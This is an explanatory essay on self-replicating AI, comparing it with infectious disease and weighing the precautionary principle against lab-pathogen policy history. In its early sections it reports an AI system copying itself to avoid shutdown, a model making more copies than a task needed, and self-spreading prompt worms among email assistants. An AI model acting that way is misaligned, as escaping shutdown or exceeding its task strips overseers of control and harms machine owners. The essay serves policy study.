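# Precaution from infectious disease research, applied to self-replicating AI

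## What is self-replicating AI, and why compare it to an infectious disease?

Self-replicating AI is an AI system that can install a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to do this in laboratory tests in the mid-2020s, usually because a researcher had told them to. A copy on someone else's machine may make further copies, and then switching off one computer won't stop them all. Public health services have long dealt with a similar problem in viruses and bacteria, so several researchers, including some biologists, have proposed borrowing from the study of infectious disease. Some of these researchers also appeal to the precautionary principle from environmental policy. Under this principle, as set out in the 1992 Rio Declaration, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against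 serious or irreversible harm.

### The parts of a working copy

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it responds to text. Any computer can copy the file that holds the weights, but the file does nothing by itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, lists three things that an AI system must transfer to copy itself: its weights, its prompt and its harness. The prompt contains the instructions that the model starts from. The harness is ordinary software that carries out the model's output as commands and feeds the results back to it, which makes the model an agent, a system that can act. The copy also needs a program to run the weights.

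The new host, the computer that will run the copy, has to supply the computing power. The largest model that Air and colleagues used takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two data-center graphics processors (GPUs), which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. A smaller model ran on a single older GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Few servers on the internet have such hardware today, but capable models are getting smaller. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned that small models might be only months away from replicating on household devices. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* mentions smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), the company said such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down".

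Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, use a more exact definition in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The system must create a running, separate copy of itself, with the same functions, on a device it can access. "Running" means that the copy can answer requests, so a file transfer alone doesn't count, and "separate" means that it keeps working after someone switches off the original. Having the same functions matters most, because a copy that can do everything the original could do can also replicate. Pan and colleagues divide the process into four stages: getting access to the target device, moving the files, starting the model and starting the agent software.

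Their definition excludes most of the best-known chatbots, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control. An agent that relies on such a model can copy its harness anywhere, but every copy depends on the company's servers, and the company can cut them all off at once. Pan and colleagues therefore chose mainly open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Air and colleagues did test Claude and GPT models, but had them install Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This measures the skills needed for self-replication, but it is not quite self-replication, since the model being installed is different from the one installing it.

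AI copies and viruses both depend on a host. No AI system makes its own chips or electricity, and a virus relies on its host for all the machinery of metabolism and copying. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that this dependence does not rule out calling AI self-replicating, because no known organism makes everything it needs to reproduce. Humans, for example, need a mate and amino acids that their bodies cannot make. Hintze also notes that, unlike viral replication, copying a weight file is exact, so a line of such copies cannot evolve, although language models could reproduce in other ways that introduce inherited errors.

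### Self-spreading prompts and ordinary worms

Researchers also use "AI worm" and "AI virus" for things that don't involve copying a model. A self-spreading prompt is text that passes from one AI application to another and causes each recipient to send it on. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built an early example, Morris-II, in 2024. They tested it on simulated email assistants, using 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in one configuration, about one in five of the messages the assistants wrote compromised a new assistant. It adds that the experiment established feasibility and that nobody had observed an uncontrolled worm on public email. The text changed the behavior of the model each assistant already had, and no weights moved between machines.

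Text can also spread between agents without tricking them. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that agents adopt and then urge on others. They put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a cause to promote. When the cause was whale welfare, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted it, wrote it into their memory files and founded a "cetacean acoustic preservation project". Harmful causes spread less readily, and a brief warning in the agents' instructions gave them near-total immunity. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited". It is also much easier to remedy than a self-replicating AI, because an operator can delete the text and warn the model, whereas someone must first find the computer on which a copied model is running.

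An ordinary computer worm also moves from machine to machine, but it contains no AI model. *Contagion on the Internet* (Wassenaar and Blaser, 2002) defines a worm as a self-contained program that replicates and sends copies to connected computers with little or no action by users. (A computer virus, in the strict sense, inserts itself into other programs.) The WannaCry worm of 2017 encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a worm can exploit only the software flaws its author chose in advance, so repairing those flaws has been enough to interrupt its spread. A language model can examine each new computer and work out a different approach, so no single repair stops it.

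The boundary between the two is not always clear. In a sealed test network, Guan and colleagues built a worm steered by an open-weight model running on machines the worm had taken over. Only machines with a GPU received the model. Smaller devices received the rest of the software and sent their queries to a GPU machine. By Pan and colleagues' definition, these smaller devices do not hold true copies, because they stop working without the GPU machine. Anyone who measures how fast such a worm spreads has to decide whether to count them.

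### Ability and tendency

Air and colleagues distinguish an AI system's capability to replicate from its propensity to try, and measured only capability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) show in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* that models capable of replicating can differ in how much they do it. They asked models to keep an online service responsive as traffic rose, without telling them to make copies. Qwen-2.5-72B-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in all ten of their trials. The Qwen model made more copies than the task required every time, 66 in total, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did, and made 20. A 100% replication rate therefore doesn't show whether a model makes more copies than it needs. The experiment provides little evidence about escape, because the copies ran inside a computer cluster that the models had permission to manage, where adding copies is routine.

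There is less evidence that AI systems try to replicate without being prompted. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though the ability it measured had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Pan and colleagues recorded cases in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself first. They had built the scenario to see whether this could happen, so the cases do not measure how often it would happen in ordinary use.

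An AI system's own tendency to replicate matters less if a person wants the copies to spread. Whoever releases a worm can write that goal into its prompt. Air and colleagues treat this deliberate use as a separate threat from an AI system that acts on its own initiative. The comparison with disease also needs the fewest assumptions in this case. A measles virus has no goals and spreads because, in a suitable host, its structure leads to more measles virus.

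### Terms from epidemiology

Epidemiology is the study of how disease spreads through populations. A handful of its terms carry over to AI copies fairly directly.

| Term | In infectious disease | For self-replicating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | A virus, bacterium or other agent that causes disease | The AI system that installs itself elsewhere |
| Host | The organism that a pathogen infects | The computer on which a copy runs |
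| Susceptible population | Everyone who could catch the disease | Reachable computers with weak enough security and enough hardware |
| Reproduction number (R) | The average number of new infections that each infection produces | The average number of new copies that each copy produces |
| Generation time | The average time between an infection and those it produces | The average time between a copy and those it produces |
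| Outbreak | More cases than people expect in a given place and period | Any chain of unauthorized copies, since the expected number is zero |
| Endemic disease | A disease that persists in a population at a fairly steady level | Copies that persist because new ones replace those that defenders remove |

An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. Suppose 100 computers each run an unauthorized copy. If R is 1.5, they produce 150 new copies, those produce 225, and the tenth generation has almost 5,800. If R is 0.8, the 100 copies produce 80, those produce 64, and the tenth generation has about 11. The chain dies out after about 500 copies, including the first 100. Public health measures can therefore end an epidemic without blocking every infection, as long as they bring R below 1 and keep it there.

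The speed of spread depends on the generation time as well as R. Each replication in Air and colleagues' tests took 30 to 60 minutes, so ten generations would take five to ten hours. With a generation time of five days, they would take about seven weeks. But the systems in these tests were given their targets, and a system that had to search for suitable computers would be slower, perhaps much slower.

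R also depends on which hosts remain uninfected, so it is not a fixed property of the pathogen. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports experiments with a prompt that spread among AI agents. Each agent infected early on passed it to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, and R fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. Transmission was uneven, as 53% of the infected agents infected no one and the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. Epidemiologists call this unevenness dispersion.

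Describing AI in the language of infectious disease does not by itself show that an epidemic is possible. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes unsafe conduct among agents in terms of mutation, contagion and recovery. The researchers tested two parts of this process. They found that information could pass between agents that were supposed to work separately. They also found that agents that did harm in 0 to 5% of normal tasks did harm in 40 to 95% of cases when they inherited another system's unsafe work in progress. This is good evidence of susceptibility, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a chain of infections.

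### How the comparison arose

The idea of a machine that reproduces is older than the idea of a computer virus. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann described a machine that could build a copy of itself. It contains its own description and uses it twice, once as instructions for building the offspring and once as data to copy into it. A computer can use an AI model's weight file in the same two ways, running it to produce the model's behavior and copying it to create another instance of the model.

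The language of disease came later. In 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, wrote an experimental program that spread by altering other programs. He called it a computer virus, a name his adviser Leonard Adleman had suggested. In 2002 Wassenaar and Blaser drew the comparison in detail. They thought the names "virus" and "worm" should be swapped, because computer worms spread fast and computer viruses spread slowly. They also observed that most people used Microsoft Windows, so one worm could reach nearly everybody, much as a single disease can spread through a field of identical plants. But people had invented all the programs they were considering, so the comparison with the evolution of microbes was loose.

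Biologists returned to the comparison in April 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. Müller studies virus evolution in Budapest, and Steels founded the AI laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, according to Quillette's *why ai is not about to go feral* (2026). Szathmáry is an evolutionary biologist known for his work with John Maynard Smith on the major transitions in evolution. The three researchers warn that AI systems able to copy themselves with inherited variation could evolve out of human control, and they want humans to keep complete, centralized control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The abstract, which The Living Library reprints, also proposes treating variants of a model as genetic material.

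The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected in the same journal that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstated how close the danger was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they invoked the precautionary principle and the COVID-19 pandemic. They argue that scientists had known how animal viruses reach people, and that stricter rules could have constrained those routes. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) accepted the warning but doubted that anyone could enforce it without measurable thresholds. They propose that regulators ask of an AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?"

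A separate proposal had appeared a year earlier in the biology journal *Organisms*. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025), an engineering researcher at King's College London, argues that machines could become dangerous long before they become very intelligent if they acquire the ability to draw energy from their surroundings and reproduce. Hossaini recommends engineering standards against machines that gather their own energy, audits of energy use to reveal unexplained activity on the internet, and containment methods adapted from epidemiology. Hossaini does not specify which containment methods would work. A language model that copies itself onto rented servers is fairly different from the self-fueling machines Hossaini describes, although it too would leave a trace in electricity use.

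Disease research might help with three tasks. The first is to work out which AI systems could begin to spread, and how, before any of them does. Virologists similarly survey animal viruses that might one day infect people. The second is to contain spread by bringing R below 1, which can be done by isolating infected computers or leaving fewer susceptible ones within reach. The third is to notice copies while there are still few of them. Wassenaar and Blaser give an example from September 2001, when the Nimda worm spread faster than any before it, and alerts to system administrators slowed it within hours of its release.

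## What does the precautionary principle require, and is it a sound rule?

People often sum up the precautionary principle as "better safe than sorry". It became popular partly because regulators had often waited too long. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, officials disregarded suspected dangers such as asbestos until someone had proved the link with disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe damage. But the slogan doesn't specify how bad a threat must be, how much evidence a government needs or how much it should give up for safety, and versions of the principle differ widely on these points.

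### The Rio wording

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) describes how the philosopher Neil Manson divides every version of the principle into a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy, all of which appear in Principle 15.

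This statement of the principle covers "serious or irreversible" damage, so either is enough. A self-replicating AI that shut down hospitals for a week would do serious damage even if engineers then removed every copy. A population of copies that nobody could remove would be irreversible even if each copy did little damage. However, the statement is about the environment, so applying it to AI extends it.

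Under the knowledge condition, states don't need full certainty before they act on a threat, but the wording sets no minimum amount of evidence to justify acting.

Under the Rio wording, the remedy must be cost-effective, which means that no cheaper measure would achieve the same aim. This is a weaker test than cost-benefit analysis, in which a government also asks whether the aim is worth the money. Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quotes a nearly identical sentence from the UN climate convention, which calls for "global benefits at the lowest possible cost". If a $1 million test protects people as well as a $1 billion ban would, the Rio wording does not support the ban.

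It does not strictly require the test either. As Turner and Hartzell point out, the sentence only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse. A government that ignored self-replicating AI because it had other priorities would still comply.

### Weak and strong versions

Other versions of the principle require much more. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, compares the Rio wording with two statements from the 1990s, one from a meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread and one from a European conference on the seas.

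| Version | Harm that triggers it | Evidence needed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty | Uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures |
| Seas at Risk declaration (1994) | A serious enough worst case | A small amount of doubt about safety | The activity stops |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects may remain unproven | Precautions, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |

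Clarke calls the Rio version weak because it is compatible with cost-benefit analysis. It only stops officials from leaving a risk out of the calculation because it is unproven. The Seas at Risk version is strong because a bad enough worst case determines the decision, whatever the benefits of the activity or the dangers of the alternatives. The Wingspread version is weak if proponents only have to show that benefits probably exceed costs, but strong if they have to show that there is no risk at all.

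Sunstein, a legal scholar, considers the weak version a truism, though a useful one. Nearly a fifth of Americans in one survey agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until "we are sure" it is a problem. Sachs (2011) defends the strong version in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, arguing that shifting the burden of proof makes firms research the risks of what they sell.

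Under a weak version of the precautionary principle, a government may regulate AI before anyone has seen a system spread by itself outside a laboratory, but it still has to compare the costs of different measures. Under a strong version, a developer would have to show, before releasing a model, that it could not become a replicator. That may be impossible for an open-weight model, because anyone can change it after release.

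### Why critics reject the strong version

Sunstein's main objection is that a strong precautionary principle rules out every option, including doing nothing, because restrictions carry risks too. Long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs, but patients may die while they wait for good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal.

Sunstein's most detailed case is arsenic in American drinking water. In 2001 the US government was considering whether to cut the legal limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion. On the worst-case estimate, the old limit caused over 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year. It might also lead water companies to close, and people would then dig private wells containing even more arsenic. Expensive rules may also cause deaths by making people poorer. Sunstein cites,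 without endorsing, an estimate of one death for every $15 million spent, which would mean about 13 deaths a year from a $200 million rule. Anyone who must avoid every possible serious harm could therefore choose neither limit.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at one danger at a time, usually a new or vivid one. An AI that copies itself across the internet is much easier to picture than the harm from a medical discovery that comes five years late because researchers could not get a model.

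Manson objects that the mere possibility of catastrophe can't justify a precaution, because the precaution might also lead to catastrophe. Manson compares the reasoning behind such a precaution with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. The standard reply is that a different god might punish exactly those who believe for that reason. Clarke retells Manson's example of the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gases. The cuts might prevent a climate disaster, but they might also cause a depression, then unrest, then a dictatorship in the United States. This story is far-fetched, but nobody can dismiss it on those grounds if mere possibility is enough to justify a precaution.

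The obvious remedy is to require a minimum of evidence for a harm. That excludes the dictatorship case, but it does not fully answer Sunstein's objection. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, notes that the contradiction returns whenever the evidence that a precaution would cause harm also meets the minimum. Turner and Hartzell add that a high minimum would make the principle useless in the uncertain cases it was meant for.

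### Attempts to repair it

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that the core of precaution is maximin, the rule in decision theory of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Because maximin compares options, it avoids Sunstein's paralysis. But it is absurd as a general rule for life. Clarke repeats an example from the economist John Harsanyi, in which a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash, so a New Yorker who followed maximin would take the dull job.

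Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to special circumstances, most of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities and care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the options they reject must have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that all the outcomes considered must be realistic, which excludes far-fetched stories like the American dictatorship, although he admits he has no precise test of realism.

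These limits make the rule plausible but narrow. Clarke objects that people usually invoke precaution when the gains matter a lot, as in the dispute over genetically modified crops, which could secure the world's food supply. Steel similarly objects that nearly every decision rule favors precaution when it prevents a catastrophe and requires giving up almost nothing, so governments learn little about hard cases from agreement on such easy ones.

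Steel's own solution is proportionality, which requires precautions to be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also count against it. For example, one version says to ban any activity that might possibly lead to irreversible harm. It cannot justify a ban on advanced AI, because the ban might also possibly lead to irreversible harm, such as by delaying a vaccine during a pandemic. A version that requires some scientific evidence of irreversible harm can justify a requirement to test models before release, if laboratory tests of self-replication count as such evidence and nobody finds similar evidence against testing. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest of the consistent precautions, which makes sense only if they protect people about equally well.

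The consistency test is the best answer to Sunstein, because it applies the same standard of evidence to the danger and to the proposed remedy. But if there is good evidence that both AI and a proposed restriction could cause irreversible harm, the restriction fails the test and the principle cannot support it. Steel accepts such results. He suggests that if no version of the principle could consistently recommend the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a precaution, then the principle cannot justify the invasion.

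In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) instead keep a very strong rule, under which an activity must wait for near-certainty that it is safe, but apply it only where harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, meaning a loss with no recovery. They answer the paralysis objection with the example of crossing a road. A pedestrian who makes a mistake may die, but the mistake doesn't cause other pedestrians to die, so ordinary risk management is enough. On this basis they allow small amounts of nuclear power, whose accidents stay fairly local, and want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants.

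They also argue that small risks of ruin add up. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin within *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in 10,000, the chance is 63% after 10,000 exposures and over 99% after 50,000. The argument assumes that *p* stays the same. If people learned enough from each exposure to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would never reach two in 10,000.

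Self-replicating AI spreads by definition, so it meets half of Taleb and colleagues' test more clearly than most technologies do. It is less clear whether it meets the other half, which is that it could cause ruin. The world recovered from the WannaCry worm, for example. Taleb and colleagues also warn that actively intervening against a threat can create new systemic risks, and they generally prefer to remove the dangerous activity or put up barriers. Their advice would support dividing a network into separate parts, but not releasing a defensive AI to hunt for hostile copies on other people's computers.

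### A worked example

The choice of rule can change the decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government must decide whether to allow the release of an open-weight model that may be able to spread without human help. Release brings a benefit of 100 units if the model is harmless, and a loss of 10,000 if it spreads and causes a disaster. Restricting the model brings no gain or loss.

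Under an expected-value rule, the government multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If *p* is the probability of disaster, the expected value of release is

100(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p* = 100 − 10,100*p*.

With *p* at 0.1%, the expected value of release is 89.9, so the government releases the model. Under maximin, the government compares the worst outcomes, a loss of 10,000 against a loss of nothing, and restricts the model. The expected value of release falls as *p* rises and reaches zero when *p* is just under 1%, so at 2% both rules lead to restriction. Under maximin the probability doesn't matter, so the government would restrict the model even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion.

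Now suppose that restriction also has a bad worst case. A hostile group might release a different replicator, and defenders who could not study the restricted model might fail to stop it. Let this loss be 12,000 and its probability one in 10,000, and assume that releasing the restricted model would prevent it. The expected value of restriction is then −1.2.

| Invented case | Expected value of release | Expected value of restriction | Expected-value rule | Maximin |
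|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance of disaster after release | 89.9 | 0 | Release | Restrict |
| 2% chance of disaster after release | −102 | 0 | Restrict | Restrict |
| 2% chance after release, and a 0.01% chance of a worse disaster after restriction | −102 | −1.2 | Restrict | Release |

In the last row, a government that follows maximin releases the model, even though disaster is 200 times more likely after release than after restriction. Maximin is therefore not always cautious. It favors restriction only if nobody can name a possible outcome of restriction that is worse than the worst outcome of release.

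Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as infinitely bad, so comparing expected values cannot settle the last row either. If both disasters count as ruin, both options have an expected value of minus infinity. Taleb and colleagues allow people to treat a risk as zero if it is small enough. But someone must then decide which risks qualify, which again raises Manson's question of how much evidence is enough.

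A government could be cautious in a less extreme way. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two reasons to concentrate on bad scenarios: ambiguity-aversion, which means deciding pessimistically when nobody can give precise probabilities, and risk-avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse scenarios. Suppose credible estimates of *p* run from 0.1% to 2%. An ambiguity-averse government could act as if *p* were 2% and restrict the model. If all the credible estimates were below 0.5%, it could release the model, even though disaster would still be possible.

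### Must policy address the worst outcome that experts consider possible?

In their July 2026 reply to Maarten Boudry, Müller and colleagues quote the Rio sentence, with "[the potential damage]" in place of "environmental degradation". They observe that experts disagree about how large a threat AI poses, and that some think human society could collapse. They conclude that "the only acceptable action" is to address the risks according to the worst possible outcomes within the range of expert opinion, and they call for immediate regulation.

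This conclusion does not follow from the Rio sentence, which only bars a government from citing uncertainty as a reason for delay. Müller and colleagues go further and tell the government which outcome to plan for. They have moved from a weak version of the principle to something close to maximin, and they need an argument such as Gardiner's to justify so large a step.

Some of Gardiner's conditions are arguably met. A social collapse caused by evolving AI would clearly be unacceptable, and nobody has a reliable probability for it. Müller and colleagues give good reasons why. AI companies disclose little about their work, and progress may speed up further progress. Müller and colleagues also point out that as AI systems become more complex, people can only test how they behave, and such tests can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing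 in 1,000 tests.

It is less clear that the outcome is realistic in Gardiner's sense. Müller and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues, but acknowledge that the ability to self-replicate did not evolve. For a collapse to happen, the copies would have to spread widely, survive attempts to remove them and do enormous harm, none of which the experiments tested. But even Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat.

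The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, and whether it is met depends on the precaution proposed. People care a lot about what they could gain from AI, so maximin does not support a general halt. It more plausibly supports a rule against AI systems that copy themselves onto computers without the owner's permission, since few people would miss such systems. Even this narrow rule needs careful wording to allow routine copying of the kind that Zhang and colleagues observed.

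Müller and colleagues also base the range on their own opinion and that of only one other expert, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection favors AIs over humans. They find it alarming that his "intuition" and theirs converge. But their April paper had already drawn on Hendrycks's argument, so the two opinions are not independent. Relying on intuition is also inconsistent with the title of their reply, which calls the threat "too grave to be left to intuition".

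Consulting more experts would not solve the problem by itself. If policy follows the worst outcome in the range, one more pessimist can change it, no matter how many optimists are in the group. An expert who thinks collapse is a one-in-a-million possibility counts as much as one who expects it within ten years. The range should also include any catastrophic possibilities that experts on medicine or national security may see in tight restrictions on AI. A better approach would be to ask a broad group for probabilities and reasons, then plan for the most pessimistic estimate that survives criticism. This would still be precautionary, and evidence could change the result.

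Müller and colleagues quote the words "cost-effective" but leave cost out of their conclusion, which, taken literally, would justify any expense that reduced the worst outcome. In their comparison with COVID-19, they also don't say what it would have cost to constrain every route by which animal viruses reach people, or which routes a government with a limited budget should have chosen.

On a milder reading of their argument, which is easier to defend, a government can take the worst credible outcome seriously and still look for the least burdensome measures that would make it much less likely. On that reading, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is already enough to justify testing models for self-replication before release. Refusing to release a model is much more burdensome, and supporters of refusal would have to show that the extra protection justifies the burden.

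## How has precaution been applied to research on dangerous pathogens?

Biologists have had to choose between light and heavy precautions since the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Scientists and governments have tried voluntary pauses, containment rules that get stricter as the risk rises, case-by-case review and a ban on funding. Most of these examples come from the United States, whose National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research.

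### Asilomar and the biosafety levels

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and carry the tumor genes into people, and Berg dropped the plan. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of work with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources), although nobody had evidence that either kind had hurt anyone. One kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

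The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that participants agreed most of the work should resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Researchers would combine physical barriers, such as hoods and sealed rooms, with biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Participants agreed to defer experiments with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

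NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Researchers then tested whether the feared risks were real. In one experiment, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the DNA in this form infected mice far less readily than the virus itself did. NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from 1978, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA work needed little special oversight. The pause had been short, had required little sacrifice, and had concerned a question that experiments could answer. It was also narrow in scope, because the organizers left deliberate misuse off the agenda.

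Laboratories now grade containment on a scale of four biosafety levels, which US health agencies set out in a 1984 manual. Each level includes the precautions of the one below. Anthropic later modeled its AI safety levels on this scale.

| Level | Typical microbes | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ones that rarely make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing, protective clothing and good practice at an open bench |
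| 2 | Ones that cause moderate disease, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted entry, specially trained staff, and safety cabinets for work that creates splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | Ones that can kill people who breathe them in, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Cabinets for all open work, two sets of self-closing doors, and ventilation that draws air inward |
| 4 | Often fatal ones without an approved vaccine or treatment, such as Nipah virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, an isolated building or zone, and decontamination of everything that leaves |

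A safety officer can easily assign a biosafety level to a microbe whose behavior is already known. Assigning one is much harder when an experiment is meant to make a microbe that does something new.

### The ferret experiments and two more pauses

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the standard animal model for human flu. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic naturally. Fouchier called his version "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Research like this, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, is called gain-of-function research.

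A US advisory board first asked both teams to publish without their methods, in case terrorists copied them, but then changed its mind, and the papers appeared in full in 2012. Flu researchers also observed a voluntary moratorium from January 2012 to February 2013 (Selgelid, 2016, *Gain-of-Function Research*). Unlike Berg and colleagues, who paused before doing the experiments they feared, the flu researchers had already made the new viruses when they paused.

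The next pause came from the White House. In 2014 staff at US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. These incidents didn't involve gain-of-function research, but they damaged confidence in laboratory safety. In October the government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* and put the number of NIH projects affected at about 18.

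### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, wanted the government to use the pause to measure the risk, and they offered a first calculation. US laboratories registered to handle dangerous agents had reported four staff infections at biosafety level 3 in 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Published models put the chance that one worker infected with a transmissible flu virus would start a global outbreak at 5% to 60%. The yearly risk of a pandemic from one laboratory is then

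0.2% × 5% = 0.01% at the low end, and 0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1% at the high end.

Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They put the toll at 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, although these inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. They multiplied deaths by the probability of a pandemic to get an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does such work. They acknowledged that the estimate might be too high, since most of these laboratories exceed biosafety level 3, or too low, since some countries have weaker standards.

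Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same accident records but reached a far lower figure. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so Fouchier put the starting rate below one in 70,000 per person per year. He then reduced it for each precaution at Erasmus MC and for the nature of the virus. The table lists these reductions with the objections that Lipsitch and Inglesby raised in their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

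| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary, and accidents can happen after a sample leaves the laboratory |
| Vaccination of staff | About 3 | The accident records already include many vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The records already include treated workers |
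| Less virus shed by vaccinated, treated workers | 100 | Clinical data suggest 5 to 8 |
| Quarantine of exposed staff | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and a worker may infect others before anyone notices |
| A virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The researchers had justified the work by its relevance to people |

Fouchier concluded that, in a laboratory with ten staff, an infection that spread to even one more person would happen less than once in 33 billion years. His figure for each laboratory is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. His estimate of the chance that a worker is infected is about 2,000 times lower than theirs, and his estimate of the chance that the infection then spreads is about 20,000 times lower.

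Fouchier assumed the three largest reductions, which together divide the risk by 100,000, rather than deriving them from accident records. Without them, his method gives a yearly risk of between one in 4 million and one in 330,000 per laboratory, which is still about 400 times lower than the other estimate.

The starting rate is doubtful too. If an event never occurs in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval. Zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.15% a year, not much below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used for all microbes. Viral infections had also occurred in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan.

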